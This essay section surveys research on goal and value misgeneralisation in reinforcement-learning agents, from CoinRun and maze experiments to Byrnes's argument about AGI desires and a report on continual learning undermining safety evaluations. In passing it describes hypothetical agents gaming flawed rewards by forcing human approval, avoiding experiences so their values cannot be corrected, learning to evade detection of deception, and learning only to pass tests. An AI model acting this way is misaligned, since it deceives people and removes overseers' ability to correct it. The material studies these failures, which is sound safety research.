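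To make the distinction precise, they compared how probable a path would be for an agent seeking some goal and for an arbitrary policy without one. In a small grid world, a policy that walked to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in their main experiments they inferred the goal from the agent's behaviour.

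### The coin and the wall

The best-known of those experiments uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives the only reward, which is 10, and ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

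They also examined the critic, using 950 images from different stages of the levels. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. This is value misgeneralisation in the sense used so far, because an agent at the end of a level with no coin there can expect little reward.

However, the critic's error on these new levels can't have caused the agent's behaviour. The agent used PPO, an on-policy algorithm whose critic influences the actor only during training, and the agent never trained on these levels.

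The actor and the critic had learned different things. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an actor that followed the critic would have stayed there or come back. The actor instead kept moving right and passed through the wall in all 114 cases. Correcting the critic might therefore leave the actor's goal unchanged.

### How a value error could steer an agent

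In other designs the critic has more influence, and a wrong estimate can determine where the agent goes. A planner may use the critic to compare plans just before acting, as the full MAD-TD agent does. An off-policy actor is trained directly to choose actions with high estimates, including in states where the critic has never had to predict a reward.

A random error would mostly make such an agent clumsy. To produce something that looks like a goal, the error has to favour the same feature across many situations. Suppose a critic adds one amount for reaching the coin and another for reaching the wall. Every training level has both in the same place, so any two amounts that add up to 10 fit the data perfectly:

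| Situation | True value | Critic A: coin 10, wall 0 | Critic B: coin 2, wall 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin beside the wall, as in training | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Coin in the middle of the level | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Wall with no coin | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Both critics have zero training error. An agent that plans with critic B will run competently past the coin to the wall. If it keeps learning, it will find less reward at the wall than predicted, which lowers the wall's share towards 0. The shares must still total 10 on the old levels, so the coin's share rises. Corrective feedback works well here, provided the agent is still learning and going to the wall does no harm.

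An ensemble of critics like B would not reveal the error, because every member would assign 8 to the bare wall. Langosco and colleagues' agents behaved consistently across random seeds, which makes shared proxies seem likely, although this is evidence about policies rather than critics. Conservative training could also make the problem worse, because the recorded behaviour always runs to the end of the level.

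### Training where the agent does worst

No amount of data from the original levels can distinguish critic A from critic B, so training needs levels where the coin is away from the wall. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when such levels are rare. Its main example is a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner.

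Ordinary training maximises the average return over all levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner then gets an average return at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may therefore produce this mouse. If the cheese is never in the corner after deployment, and ignoring it lowers the return by 0.8 each time, the mouse's average loss rises to 0.8. Their first theorem generalises this example, showing that a policy with the wrong goal can be nearly optimal in training, though not that training will find that policy.

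Regret-based training changes the objective. Regret is the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy gets. An adversary picks the distribution of levels, $\Lambda$, to make the average gap as large as possible, and the policy $\pi$ tries to make it small:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\Big[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)\Big]$$

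Here $\theta$ is a level and $V$ is the true expected return, not a critic's estimate. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps presenting levels where the cheese is somewhere else.

The policy observes which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level and the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any distribution of levels the adversary could choose, including the one met after deployment. The guarantee is weaker when the policy observes only part of the level.

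Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds with PPO agents. They compared training on randomly drawn levels with two regret-based methods. One stores and replays levels with high estimated regret, and the other also makes edited copies of them. The share of levels that separated the true goal from the proxy ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines.

When the cheese was usually in the corner, agents trained on random levels learned the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels placed it elsewhere. Every regret-based method succeeded with 1% of such levels, and some succeeded with less. In a second maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was already enough for training on random levels. In CoinRun, 2% was enough. These results suggest that no single percentage is enough in every environment.

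The third task involved collecting keys to open chests, with a reward only for opening chests. Keys were scarce in training but plentiful in the test, so an agent that had learned to hoard keys wasted time. The method that edits levels did worse here than training on random levels. It estimated the best possible return in a level from the highest return the agent had achieved there, and the agent seldom did well by chance in levels with few chests, so the method underestimated the regret. When a separate program calculated the exact best return, the same method was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero. Such a program would rarely exist outside a toy world, so the method's success depends on estimating the best return well, which is itself difficult.

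It also depends on being able to train in the unusual levels and having a correct reward there. A simulator can often supply the levels, but a correct reward is harder to ensure. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases.

### Goals left over from earlier tasks

The order of a continual learner's tasks is not usually chosen by an adversary. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how that order affects what an agent pursues. Their PPO agents learned to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Most were then trained to reach a different object in a second stage. Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 episodes per pair.

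The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly, given that they had never had to choose between rewarded objects in training. A single score for each object predicted the more popular of two objects in about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting. Features of the first goal still attracted the agents after the second stage, even when the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, such as shape, that feature became more attractive, and the second goal's new colour gained much less appeal than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of two such goals could significantly change the agent's final preferences.

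Shape usually mattered more than colour, but in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The feature an agent learns to pursue seems to depend on details of the images and the training, so a designer would have to test which one it learned.

These measurements are of policies' choices, so they don't show whether a critic's values persist in the same way. A replay buffer, which PPO lacks, would also keep the first goal's rewards in training for longer. That could prolong the old preference or, if the buffer still holds data from both tasks, help the critic distinguish the tasks.

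### Too much updating or too little

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that continuing to update the value function would replace the problem of persistent old goals with a different one. He considers a hypothetical future artificial general intelligence (AGI) built as an actor-critic agent with a learned model of the world. One learning process improves the model, and another, similar to temporal-difference learning, updates the value function. Because the agent uses the value function to judge its plans, Byrnes treats it as the agent's desires.

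Continued updates make the agent's goals match the reward function more closely, including its flaws. If human approval is part of the reward, an agent could score well by forcing people to approve, and its value estimate for that plan might be accurate. More accurate critics therefore don't protect against this failure, and could make it more likely. Sahoo and colleagues' experiment on reward hacking, discussed earlier, involved a flawed reward of this kind but provided only weak evidence.

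Stopping the updates leaves the agent with whatever desires it has at that point, which depend on the order of its experiences. Byrnes considers this a smaller difficulty than the looseness of concepts such as "human flourishing", which are bundles of associations that new technology or social change can separate. A person in an unfamiliar moral situation can keep consulting innate reactions, but an agent whose values no longer update has no equivalent source of correction, so it may extend the concept in a way people would find plainly wrong.

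An agent with enough foresight could also stop the updates itself by avoiding experiences that would change its values, just as Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to start wanting them. This is good for the designer if the agent's present values are good, but if they are bad, it cuts off the feedback that would correct them.

Byrnes offers no complete solution, but he considers selective updating more promising than stopping all updates. He suggests that people learn compassion from others who are present and do not unlearn it when those others are absent. Stopping early would fail if the agent learned the bad desire first. For example, an agent might learn to avoid getting caught misleading people before it learned to avoid misleading them, because getting caught brings the immediate penalty.

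His argument is conceptual, and its first half assumes that more updates bring values closer to the reward. However, the values of the off-policy critics described earlier often diverged as updates accumulated. An agent could also exploit the reward's flaws where it has plenty of data and extrapolate badly elsewhere. One reader made a similar point in the comments, that the two problems occur together and a compromise between them would not be enough.

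Another commenter questioned whether AI would extrapolate moral concepts so badly. Models such as Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic, already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases. The commenter argued that much of morality comes from culture, which a model can learn from text. They also argued that human instincts are a poor standard, since people lived alongside slavery for most of history and accepted it. The commenter would rather have a being with Claude Opus's morality rule the world than a randomly chosen human.

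Byrnes agreed that today's language models are "basically fine" and attributed this mainly to their training on human writing. He also thinks many apparently strange scenarios are familiar to them from science fiction. He is concerned about later systems that rely more on reinforcement learning and less on imitation. *Foom & Doom 2*, another of his essays, says that a language model produces an output mostly because a human would do so in similar circumstances, whereas the future agent he has in mind would produce it as part of a plan it wants to carry out. The dispute is therefore largely about how people will train future systems, and good moral judgement in current models can't settle it.

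### Critics that reason before they estimate

Researchers can also measure value errors directly in language models. In mathematics, the value of a half-finished solution is the probability that the model will go on to reach the right answer. Researchers can estimate this probability by restarting the model from that point many times and counting how often it succeeds.

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, used this method to compare two kinds of critic. The usual kind reads the partial solution and outputs a number. Their generative critic first writes out its reasoning, then gives a score from 0 to 10. They trained both on the eventual results of solutions by a fixed model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar problems. The table gives the mean squared error, with values scaled from 0 to 1:

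| Test problems | Shift from training | Usual critic | Generative critic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, the training source | none | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 20.3% |
| MATH500, easier mathematics | mild | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 39.3% |
| AIME 2024, harder mathematics | moderate | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 52.5% |
| GPQA, general science | high | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 48.5% |

The generative critic was more accurate throughout, and its relative advantage was larger on all three unfamiliar sets. But the errors did not rise steadily as the shift grew. Both critics were more accurate on AIME than on problems from the training source, probably because the model fails most AIME problems, so a low estimate is usually right. The columns are therefore more useful for comparing how well the two critics generalise than for judging how much a given shift reduces accuracy.

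The generative critic was also better at ranking, picking the best of eight possible next steps 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the usual critic and 12.5% for guessing. When Shan and colleagues used it to train the model, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks reached 51.9%, compared with 50.4% with the usual critic and 50.2% with GRPO, a popular method that has no critic. This modest gain required about 2.1 times as much computation per training round as standard PPO.

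GPT-5, a much stronger model, estimated values less accurately than the trained critic. Given the same instructions but no special training, it had an error of 0.129, compared with the critic's 0.051. The correct value depends on which model will finish the solution, so the instructions include that model's size and recent success rate. Removing this information raised the trained critic's error to 0.058. Similar information might help a critic that learns from old policies' data, but Shan and colleagues did not test this. They trained their critics on complete solutions without bootstrapping, and none of their tests distinguished the intended goal from a proxy.

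### When the tested agent keeps changing

Learning after release also makes it harder to certify an agent as safe. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users. Some users object when it refuses a request, many for legitimate reasons. If the assistant learns to satisfy users, it may gradually refuse less often, even without an attack or a deliberate change by its developers. It could also forget its safety training, because the same weights store that training and its other skills. After enough updates, the original test results no longer describe the deployed system.

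These arguments apply to learning agents in general, with or without a critic. In January 2026 the Initiative considered continual learning at scale still some way off for the leading models, but Cursor Tab's two-hour update cycle already leaves little time to evaluate each version thoroughly.

The proposed responses include logging what a system learns, separating the parts that learn from the parts that keep it safe, and retesting the system whenever it drifts too far from the version that passed. Constant testing is risky because a system that learns from the tests may learn only to pass them. A limit on drift would resemble ANCHOR's restraint on the actor, but even a small permitted change could take an agent into situations that nobody has tested.
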